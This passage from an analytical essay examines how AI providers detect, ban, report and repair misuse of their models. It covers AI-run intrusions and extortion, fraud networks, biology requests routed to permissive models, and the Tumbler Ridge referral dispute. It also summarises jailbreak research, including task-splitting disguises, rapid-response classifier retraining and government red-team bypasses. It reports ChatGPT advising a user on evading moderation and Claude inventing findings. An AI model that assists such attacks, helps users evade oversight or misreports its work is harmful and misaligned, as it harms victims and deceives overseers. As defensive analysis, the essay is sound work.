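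It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. CrowdStrike says that AI is speeding attackers up, though it sells protection against them. Mandiant attributes the faster hand-offs to closer cooperation, in which the first group installs the second group's software during the break-in. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most of them to ordinary human and systemic failures. These views are compatible, because AI can make an attack faster without being the reason it succeeds. The rise in dwell time has little to do with AI. Mandiant attributes it mainly to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, in which the intruders want to stay hidden.

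Newer evidence more strongly suggests that AI is speeding up attacks. Anthropic describes break-ins between December 2025 and August 2026 that took two to three hours because AI agents did most of the work. Anthropic says these cases are unusual, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. If a theft takes three hours and the victim needs 14 days to notice it, detection takes more than a hundred times as long as the theft. An AI provider may detect the attack sooner, since the model carrying it out runs on the provider's own servers.

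Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortion case that gives some idea of how much a provider can still prevent. Within a month, one criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, against possibly 17 or more organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped him break in, copy files and work out how much each victim could pay. He threatened to publish the data unless he received between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

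Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) says that the company banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. At 17 victims a month, discovery a week earlier would have spared about four organisations. For the existing victims, the ban came too late to prevent the theft, and nobody could make the criminal delete his copies. The ransom notes gave them 48 to 72 hours to call the police, change passwords and prepare the people whose records might appear online.

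The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 ran faster and with less human help. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

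In one example from that campaign, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting into a network, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a company's database, while a human spent at most twenty minutes. A complete theft could therefore take three to ten hours.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. Ten days is long enough for at least two dozen such thefts in a row, so the accounts it found last could have done a good deal of damage by then. One handicap for the operators was that Claude exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results.

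The group had probably gained access to some victims' systems before the investigation began or while it was under way. Evidence suggests that once the first phase had succeeded, the group passed this access to other teams for longer-term spying. Those teams could continue without Claude, and only the victims could remove them. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage cases suggests how long removal might have taken without a warning.

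A warning about a theft is most useful when the victim can cancel what was stolen. In 2026, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft, broke into a software supplier and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all of the work, which took about 34 hours. A login token works only until its owner cancels it, so a customer who hears of the theft the same day can make the token useless, but personal records stolen in the same kind of break-in stay useful to criminals for years.

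Warnings that defenders share about malware are also losing their value. When defenders discover a piece of malware, they usually share a description of it so that security products elsewhere can recognise it. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected. As a result, a description that might once have delayed an attacker for weeks may be out of date within hours.

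### Fraud and influence campaigns

A late response works better against fraud, because the damage consists of many small losses and the offender keeps needing the model. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a Chinese company with more than 20 dating apps, where Claude wrote the messages for most of the profiles users could match with. In two weeks, about 4,700 invented personas sent some 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The apps charged users for messaging and matching while claiming that everyone on them was human.

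Upfront refusal had little basis in this case. The company's instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. The pattern showed only in the number of personas and the way the accounts were run. Each day of delay allowed about 170,000 more messages, and a ban on any day could still prevent the messages that would have followed. But some victims were seriously ill or in distress, so even a fraud made up of small payments can do lasting harm to a few people.

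A ban accomplishes less if the fraud doesn't depend on AI. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found that offenders mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". A scammer who used ChatGPT to write more convincing messages can go back to writing less convincing ones, so the ban reduces his income without ending the scam.

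He can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other companies' models. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same title describes a Chinese operator who used several models at different stages of his work. In such cases each provider controls only part of the operation, and a ban by one of them may delay it by an afternoon.

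Even very late detection can often work against influence campaigns, because their harm comes from an audience, which takes time to build. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic includes the case among those it stopped from December 2025 onwards, so the network had been running for several months. By then, hardly any real readers had engaged with it.

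The delay matters more when the operator already has an audience. Another user, whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, used Claude to produce news for a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily. Each item could reach listeners within hours, and banning the user later could not undo that. Anthropic found this operation only after a tip from outside researchers.

Operators can also prepare for a ban. A man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce false news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a political party. His software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them on YouTube a month or more ahead. If Anthropic had banned every account at once, the videos already scheduled would still have appeared unless YouTube removed them. Anthropic shared what it knew with the platforms, the only kind of late response that could have stopped those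 videos.

### Biological weapons and the dispute over a few answers

Biological weapons take the longest to develop and can cause the most harm. If an amateur needs the model's help for months and then has to grow, test and spread a pathogen, both the provider and the police have time to stop him. But once he releases a pathogen that spreads between people, the provider can do nothing to limit the harm.

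The main disagreement is over how long a misuser would need access to the model. Redwood Research assumed hundreds of requests, because amateurs trying to make a weapon get stuck repeatedly and would need many hours of advice. The opposing view is that a few answers could be enough if the model supplied one very good idea or, like a much better search engine, led the user straight to the right document. Redwood doubted this but acknowledged that it lacked expertise in biosecurity.

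The opposing view matters even to a provider who thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an attacker needs only ten answers, and otherwise he needs 100. If each request has a 5% chance of being detected, he completes the work undetected about 12% of the time, and nearly all of that risk comes from the ten-answer case. An expert who is 80% confident that weapons take many answers therefore still has good reason to want dangerous requests refused upfront.

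As far as Anthropic knows, its 2026 report contains the first cases of this kind that an AI company has published. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. Several of them hid their locations, and their research could help prevent disease or cause it.

One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. This fits Redwood's description of long projects. The biology classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so he used two of the weakest models, and Anthropic judged that they gave him mostly clerical help. Upfront refusal didn't stop the project, but it reduced the help he could get from Claude before anyone noticed him.

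Another user had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The application included the hypothesis, the experiments and the doses, and took about an hour. A reviewer would not normally have finished checking a flag within that hour, and the classifier did not block the request, because the research was meant to weaken the virus. The account belonged to a reseller and had existed only briefly.

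The case shows that models now complete in one sitting some tasks that used to need weeks of advice. Redwood's estimate of hundreds of requests dates from early 2024, when models needed far more guidance. But the hour spent on the grant application does not settle the dispute in favour of the opposing view, because an application comes at the beginning of a project that may take years, and this applicant worked with a laboratory that already had the staff and equipment for dangerous viruses.

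An expert in a state laboratory also depends less on the model than an amateur does. He can do the work without it, only more slowly, so a ban does little more than delay him. The amateur whom Redwood had in mind can't easily get the model's knowledge elsewhere, so losing access might end his project.

Bans have not reliably delayed misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped shut down the relays that hid the users' location, and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days. He then sent requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models, and the chikungunya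 research continued.

Anthropic now thinks that advanced biological capabilities are safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users, since a classifier can't tell what an expert intends. Redwood's plan also began with passport checks, so the two approaches overlap. They differ mainly in how much they rely on catching an attacker partway through a project. This was Redwood's main defence, while Anthropic blocks the most dangerous requests from the general public and also uses monitoring.

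The delay between an attacker getting help from a model and causing harm gives others some time to act. Most routes to a biological weapon involve physical steps, such as ordering DNA, buying equipment and finding somewhere to work. Suppliers or the police can notice these steps whichever model the attacker used, even if no AI provider saw the conversations. But this protection works only if someone is checking the orders, and it would weaken if the equipment became cheap and common.

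### What the published cases leave out

To find out how quickly a provider responds, an outsider needs to know when the misuse began, when the provider noticed it and when it acted. Few published cases include all three dates.

| Case | Start | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Not published, but attacks spanned about a month | June 2025 | Ban on discovery |
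| Chinese espionage campaign | Not published | Mid-September 2025 | Bans over ten days |
| French network of false news sites | Mid-2025 | Not clear | Ban in December 2025 or later |
| Sexual images made with Grok | Late December 2025 | Within days, in public | Limits on 9 and 14 January 2026 |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | Not published | Ban by August 2026 |
| Chikungunya research platform | Not published | May 2026 | Bans in May, operator back within days |

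Only the Grok episode has all three, and it took place in public. The dates for the drone swarm show that the whole operation lasted at most about three and a half months. OpenAI's total of 40 networks does not show how long each had been active.

A more serious problem is that providers can report only the misuse they caught. Suppose 100 people misuse a model. Half get what they want within a day, and the other half run operations that last two months. If the provider needs a week to notice misuse, it catches all the slow offenders and none of the fast ones. Its report will describe 50 operations, all of which it stopped before they finished. A reader might conclude that detection nearly always works in time, although it failed in half the cases.

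Because of this selection bias, the reports over-represent the kind of misuse that detect-and-respond handles best. Large, repetitive operations are easier to find because they produce many requests and run for a long time. Someone who needed three answers and got them leaves almost nothing to investigate, so the absence of such people from the reports is weak evidence that they don't exist.

Larger samples also leave out misuse that nobody has detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but these included only offenders whom its systems or investigators had found. Mandiant's dwell times are affected too, because they can be measured only for intrusions that someone has discovered. The true median may therefore be longer than 14 days.

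Choosing which cases to publish adds a bias in the other direction. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, and that they "aren't typical misuse". The average offender is presumably less skilled and does less damage than a Russian espionage group. Readers of the reports may therefore overestimate both how serious a typical case is and how often the provider catches it.

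Comparing the misuse a provider finds with the misuse outsiders find would help estimate how much the provider misses. Suppose journalists, police and other companies find 20 operations that used a model, and the provider had already caught 12 of them. Its detection rate would be about 60%, so if it had caught 60 operations in total, roughly 100 would exist. Ecologists count fish in a lake the same way. This method would probably overestimate the detection rate, because operations careless enough for a journalist to find are also easier for a monitor to catch.

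Providers already have some of the data for this. Outside researchers led Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and public reporting helped it find the accounts of North Korean IT workers in 2025. No provider seems to have published how often it had already found an operation that outsiders brought to its attention.

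## Acting against the user: suspensions, bans and police reports

Once reviewers have confirmed misuse, the provider must decide what to do about the user. Organisations that defend computer networks follow a set procedure at this stage, called incident response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the main American guidance, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) revised in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Its definition of an incident includes a breach of an acceptable-use policy, so it fits misuse of an AI model as well as a break-in.

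The previous version, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. Incidents were relatively rare then, and teams usually dealt with each one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version organises the work under six functions: Govern, Identify and Protect for preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover for the incident itself.

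| Step | On a company's network | At an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Confirm the incident and judge its urgency | Review the flagged account and decide which cases come first |
| Containment | Isolate an infected machine | End the conversation or pause the account |
| Eradication | Disable breached accounts and close the way in | Ban the user, find linked accounts, block new ones |
| Notification | Tell customers, regulators and sometimes the police | Warn likely victims, tell the police |
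| Information sharing | Describe the attack to other organisations | Warn other AI companies and online platforms |
| Recovery | Restore the systems | Restore users suspended by mistake, repair the safeguard |

An AI provider that bans a user protects its own service, but the people at risk are elsewhere, unlike in a network intrusion, where the company that expels the intruder is also the victim. Notification is one task among many in the NIST guidance, but for an AI provider it may be the only one that can still affect the harm.

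Much of the advice also applies to AI misuse. Teams should rank incidents by likely damage and urgency, not order of arrival. They should consider how long each containment measure will last, from an emergency fix removed within hours to a permanent one. They should set criteria in advance for calling the police and name the people who will call. They should also look for the same attacker elsewhere, because an attack they have only partly found can continue against other targets.

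OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives an example of such a search. The investigation began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community based in Israel, whose website had copied academic work and an index that presented Russia's "sovereignty" favourably. Much of the operation would have stayed hidden if OpenAI had looked only at the posts. OpenAI published its findings and banned a cluster of accounts that promoted the organisation.

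Nelson and colleagues also describe a choice between stopping an attacker at once and watching him to gather evidence. They warn that waiting can be dangerous because he may reach other systems in the meantime. An AI provider faces the same choice when it suspects that an account belongs to a larger group. If it decides to watch, its own model may go on helping the attacker.

### What makes a ban hold

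A person whose account is banned can often open another. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. To do this, it has to recognise the same person behind a new name, for instance from a payment card, a phone number or a device. This is harder when someone uses a free service with a new email address, because the company has little information to match. Matching by device can also mistake unrelated people who share a computer for the same person.

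Identity checks make a ban much harder to evade, which is why Redwood Research's plan for biology depends on passports. But the provider has to check everyone to keep out a few people, and it has to store documents that could attract thieves. It also turns away honest people who lack the right papers.

A company's own staff can also weaken a ban by suggesting a way around it. Harrison Dupré mentions in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged users to open a new account after a deactivation.

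Identity checks also don't stop a banned user from moving to a competitor's model or a downloaded one. Companies could make it harder to move to a competitor by sharing lists of banned people, but then a person banned by mistake at one company might lose access to all of them. Sharing descriptions of methods of misuse, as Nelson and colleagues recommend for network attacks, is safer because each company can search its own records and judge for itself. Neither kind of sharing stops a banned user from using a downloaded model.

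Even a successfully enforced ban has little effect on a person who mainly wanted to talk about violence, since he doesn't depend on the model. It also prevents the provider from seeing whether he is becoming more dangerous. If he returns under another name, the new account lacks the old one's record unless someone connects the two.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

People can appeal against OpenAI's decisions, and the company says it reviews those appeals. There seem to be no public figures on how many it receives, how many succeed or how many bans turn out to be mistakes.

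Even a published success rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 users and is wrong about 300 of them. Of those 300, 100 appeal and 80 get their accounts back. Another 2,000 users appeal bans that were justified, and all of them lose. The provider could truthfully report that it upholds 96% of appealed bans, while 220 wrongly banned users remain locked out. To measure its mistakes, it would need different reviewers to re-judge a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

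A provider can act on weaker evidence when the action is easy to reverse. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A novelist flagged by mistake can start a new conversation or wait for the pause to end, but a mistaken ban lasts until someone corrects it.

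A police report is harder to reverse than a suspension or a ban. If the report was a mistake, the provider can't make the police forget what they have read or undo a visit to someone's home. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a report than for a ban. OpenAI applied this higher standard to a user in British Columbia in June 2025.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated tools flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account that month for describing scenarios of gun violence. Human reviewers read the conversations. Harrison Dupré, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT.

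On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the province. She then went to her former school and killed five students aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant, before killing herself at the age of 18. Another 27 people were injured.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter to the community for the company's failure to tell the police about the account. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in San Francisco later that month. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more. They accused OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

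British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy". Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

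The Korean lawyer Jung (정, 2026) writes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that OpenAI has admitted banning the account and not telling the police, but that an apology for this is not an admission of legal liability. According to Jung, the plaintiffs still have to establish how specific the conversations were, who made the decision and whether a report would have prevented the attack.

| What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI answers |
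|---|---|
| Safety staff recommended telling the police, and Altman and other leaders overruled them | It denies that particular executives took part in the decision |
| The global affairs team blocked the recommendation | It denies this |
| The messages showed that she was planning an attack | Reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police |
| ChatGPT accepted and reinforced her violent thinking | By its count, ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help |
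| Updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get | She disliked the updates, wrote that she would use another AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90% |

The claim about the global affairs team, which a veteran political strategist leads, comes from Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The wording of the threshold comes from EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, which also reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the police.

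OpenAI first asked the court in September to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. On 3 December, the judge refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations entirely sealed, but she let the parties black out references to third parties and practical instructions for making weapons. Four days later, OpenAI filed another motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes this motion, in which the company gives the figures on refusals and denies that it had a duty to warn.

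### Why the ban did not reach the harm

Detection worked in this case. The monitor flagged the account, people read it, and OpenAI banned it about eight months before the attack. That would have been early enough with most kinds of misuse. But the ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, and she did not need ChatGPT to carry out a shooting.

If OpenAI's account of her later behaviour is right, a stricter ban might only have sent her to another company's model sooner. Only someone near her could have intervened, and the obvious way for OpenAI to reach such a person was to report her to the police.

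The 1,800 refusals are a weaker defence than they look. They suggest that the model often declined to help, but the number doesn't show what it declined or what it answered in between. Repeated refusals are also evidence about a user, so if many came after the ban, OpenAI had a second series of warnings from an account it could perhaps have linked to the first. The same article cites a finding by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT gave her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

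It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025. The reviewers did not know the outcome that now makes their decision look plainly wrong. Judging them fairly requires knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that year without telling the police, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. The police could easily have looked into twenty such accounts, but if there were 20,000, a rule that covered Van Rootselaar would also have sent officers to thousands of people who were writing stories or venting anger.

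Requiring a threat to be imminent does not suit such cases. The requirement makes sense for emergency calls, where officers must leave at once. In June 2025, though, the attack was eight months away, so a reviewer who judged the timing correctly could have decided not to report the threat. The delay also left the police more time to prevent the attack, by talking to the family or checking for guns. A better rule would use the seriousness and credibility of a threat to decide whether to report it, and its imminence to decide how fast.

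### More referrals, and who reads them

OpenAI published its current criteria for notifying the police on 28 April 2026, the day before the first lawsuits became public. It notifies them when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

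This seems broader than a test for planning, but it still includes imminence. Outsiders can't tell whether Van Rootselaar's first account would have met the new criteria. Harrison Dupré criticised OpenAI for leaving Tumbler Ridge out of the announcement and for giving little detail about how it assesses risk.

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no breakdown by place or outcome and no earlier quarter for comparison. The number therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI now reports more readily than it did in 2025, or how many of the people it referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months.

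A calculation with invented figures illustrates the tradeoff in choosing a threshold for referrals. OpenAI would make 800 referrals a year at a rate of 200 a quarter. Suppose one in 100 concerns a person who would otherwise attack someone, and the police prevent half of those attacks. The referrals would then prevent four attacks a year, but 792 of the people reported would never have attacked anyone.

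Now suppose OpenAI lowers its threshold and makes 8,000 referrals, ten times as many. The additional 7,200 are weaker cases, of which one in 1,000 concerns a future attacker. If the police still prevent half of the attacks, they prevent between three and four more. But if they have less time for each report and prevent only a quarter of all the attacks, the total prevented falls from 4 to 3.8. Security analysts miss real attacks for the same reason when they get too many alerts.

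Reports about child sexual abuse are already far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with roughly two police referrals a day in the third quarter. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline and passes reports on to the police. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about. The evidence is also often clearer than in cases of violence, since an image can match the code of a known file, while a violent conversation may be fiction.

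If checking one report took half an hour, OpenAI's reports alone would require about 44 people working eight hours every day, before any investigation began. Many other companies report to the same place. OpenAI's count shows how many reports it sent, but not how many led to an investigation, an arrest or a child's rescue.

OpenAI seems to think that the later stages need help. Its *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes changes to laws, company practices and safeguards, partly so that investigators can act on reports more quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced support for the police who investigate these crimes. Such support may do more good than additional reports if investigators are already short of time. Providers can also help by sending reports that explain why a case is urgent and whether a person has checked it.

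### Is there a duty to warn?

American law does not usually require people to warn others about what a third person might do, but therapists are an exception. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. In its motion, it says a therapist's duty arises from a "serious threat against a readily identifiable person". Some differences between therapists and chatbot companies support OpenAI's argument. A therapist has professional training, sees a limited number of patients and can question a worrying patient further. A chatbot company knows most of its users only through text, and many of them write about violence for harmless reasons.

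The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was no longer in the position of a stranger, because its staff had read this user's messages and found them serious enough for a ban. They also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because its design encouraged violent thinking, a claim that would not depend on any duty to call the police.

Jung adds that a company's internal threshold for reporting does not determine what the law requires. Even if OpenAI shows that its reviewers followed the rule, a court may still find that the rule was too lax.

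A finding against OpenAI could create a bad incentive. Jung argues that once a company searches for dangerous conversations and has people review them, a court may regard it as controlling the risk. A company that never looked could then bear less liability than one that looked and made a wrong decision. The safest legal strategy would be to monitor less or to leave out human review.

A lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, may test this. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies a duty to warn there too, and says it could not have known what the gunman planned. If OpenAI won that case because it did not know and lost the Canadian ones because it did, other companies would notice that knowing had made it liable. According to Harrison Dupré, the accused man asked in his last message before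 the killings how to switch off the safety on his gun, and ChatGPT reportedly gave detailed instructions. By then a report to the police could not have arrived in time, and only a refusal could have made a difference, though perhaps a small one.

The incentive to avoid monitoring is limited because a court could also find a company negligent for failing to monitor a foreseeable danger. After Tumbler Ridge, large providers would struggle to claim that they had not thought of this one. Legislators could weaken the incentive by protecting companies that monitor, follow published criteria and report in good faith. The *Child Protection Blueprint* similarly calls for state laws that encourage "rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers".

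A broad duty to warn would lead companies to report almost everything, because they would be liable only for the reports they failed to make. People might then stop telling a chatbot that they are angry or suicidal, and the provider would lose its chance to direct them to help. A report can also endanger the user in a country where the police are violent or the government persecutes its critics.

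Referrals also bypass a check that applies when the police approach the company first. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) hands over user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a court order, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests. When OpenAI contacts the police first, its own staff decide whether the danger is great enough, and the user has no chance to object.

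Users may have less legal protection than they expect. OpenAI had argued for keeping Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed by citing the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when certain companies may disclose the messages they hold. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Korean law is stricter. Jung writes that a company that voluntarily gives conversations to the police there may have to prove that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger. The company risks a privacy claim if it reports and a negligence claim if it doesn't.

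Jung advises companies in this position to decide in advance how specific and imminent a threat must be to justify calling the police, and who will make the decision. Jung also advises them to record the reasons for each decision in a form that nobody can alter later. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, such a record would help settle who decided not to call the police, and why.

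## Repairing safeguards after a jailbreak is found

A ban removes one offender, but the jailbreak still works for anyone else who learns it. To stop them, the provider has to repair the safeguard, and the harm they can do in the meantime depends on how long the repair takes.

Safeguards meant to withstand every attack have a poor record, as O'Gara noted. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers had publicly broken some of the best new ones within hours of their release. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, proposed that providers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears.

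### Learning from a single example

Suppose a monitor finds one successful jailbreak, which hid a request for malware inside another task. The provider gives this example to a language model, which summarises how the trick works and writes similar prompts asking for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this step "jailbreak proliferation" and generated 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak. The provider then trains its classifier on the new prompts, mixed with harmless requests so that it doesn't block everything.

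RapidResponseBench, a benchmark built to test the idea, includes six kinds of attack. Some disguise a request by encoding it or placing it inside a harmless task, while others gradually push the model towards complying over a long conversation or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. The targets were GPT-4o and two small downloadable models, each with a classifier that screened requests. Each kind of attack also had a variant that the defences had not seen, to imitate an attacker who changes methods after a repair.

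The researchers compared five defences:

- retraining the classifier on the generated attacks
- having a language model write text-matching rules to filter attacks out
- training a much simpler classifier on a numerical summary of each prompt
- showing the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks alongside each new request
- adding text to each request that is meant to neutralise the attack

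Retraining worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold and that of the variants more than 15-fold. The text-matching rules also did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on variants than retraining did, which is the usual weakness of signatures.

Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Averaged over the familiar attacks and the variants, the attack success rate was about 12% when the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when they used all the generated ones. Using a more capable model to write the generated examples helped less.

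Even at a 1.3% success rate, a persistent attacker would have a 73% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a monitor may detect a hundred failures in a row, so the repair and the monitoring support each other. The test also used a fixed collection of attacks, none of them designed against the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may find ways to exploit it.

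All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, though retraining added very few refusals. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations whose creators had filtered out inappropriate content. The researchers also trained the defences on WildChat requests, which they think partly explains the good result. The test therefore gives little idea of how a repair would affect dual-use requests.

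The benchmark also assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, though not while the model is writing it. In the experiments, the researchers used another language model to label which attacks had succeeded, and treated its labels as correct. A real provider has to find the first example among millions of conversations, and can't learn from an attack that the offline monitor also misses.

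### How long the safeguard stays open

Peng and colleagues would expect rapid response to prevent real misuse under three conditions. The provider has to find the jailbreak before malicious users do much with it. It also has to repair the safeguard quickly, which requires a clear procedure and a fast way to test and release changes. Finally, a single failure must do little damage. They write that rapid response alone may be inadequate if one harmful answer can cause a catastrophe.

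If people usually try a new jailbreak on something trivial first, such as getting the model to swear, the provider may catch it before anyone uses it for something dangerous. But someone who already has a dangerous purpose may skip that step.

How quickly a provider notices a jailbreak can matter more than how quickly it repairs the safeguard. Suppose that after each repair, attackers need 30 days to find another jailbreak. If the provider then takes 5 days to notice it and 15 to repair the safeguard, the safeguard is open on 20 of every 50 days, or 40% of the time. Cutting the repair to 1 day reduces this to 6 of every 36 days, or 17%. Even an instant repair would leave the safeguard open 14% of the time, because the provider would still take 5 days to notice the jailbreak.

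The calculation depends equally on how fast attackers find the next jailbreak. If they needed only one day, the safeguard of the provider that repairs in one day would be open six days out of seven.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that skilled attackers can be this fast. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the advantage shifted between defenders and attackers within months. In January, defenders seemed to be ahead because of Anthropic's improved classifiers. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack that needs only the target system's responses. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. When it tested Claude Fable 5, it found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks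 within days.

The institute's staff are among the best in the world at this, and most criminals would need longer. But once a method exists, less skilled people can copy it. These results make it less likely that a provider can rely on repairs alone, because each repair may work for only a short time. They don't overturn Peng and colleagues' finding that a classifier can learn a kind of attack from very few examples.

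### Three weeks without Claude Fable 5

The first big public test of a repair came after a jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the technique Amazon's researchers had found was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

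Anthropic received the export control order at 5:21 p.m. that day. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter contained no details of the security concern.

CNAS gives a mostly secondhand account of the government's side. Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had broken the safeguards and could apparently extract information useful for cyberattacks. The administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department issued the order, the first time the United States had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

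There is a reasonable case for acting this quickly. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. On the first day, nobody outside Anthropic could be sure whether the bypass was narrow. A successful attack on a bank or a power grid may do irreversible damage, while an unnecessary suspension can be reversed.

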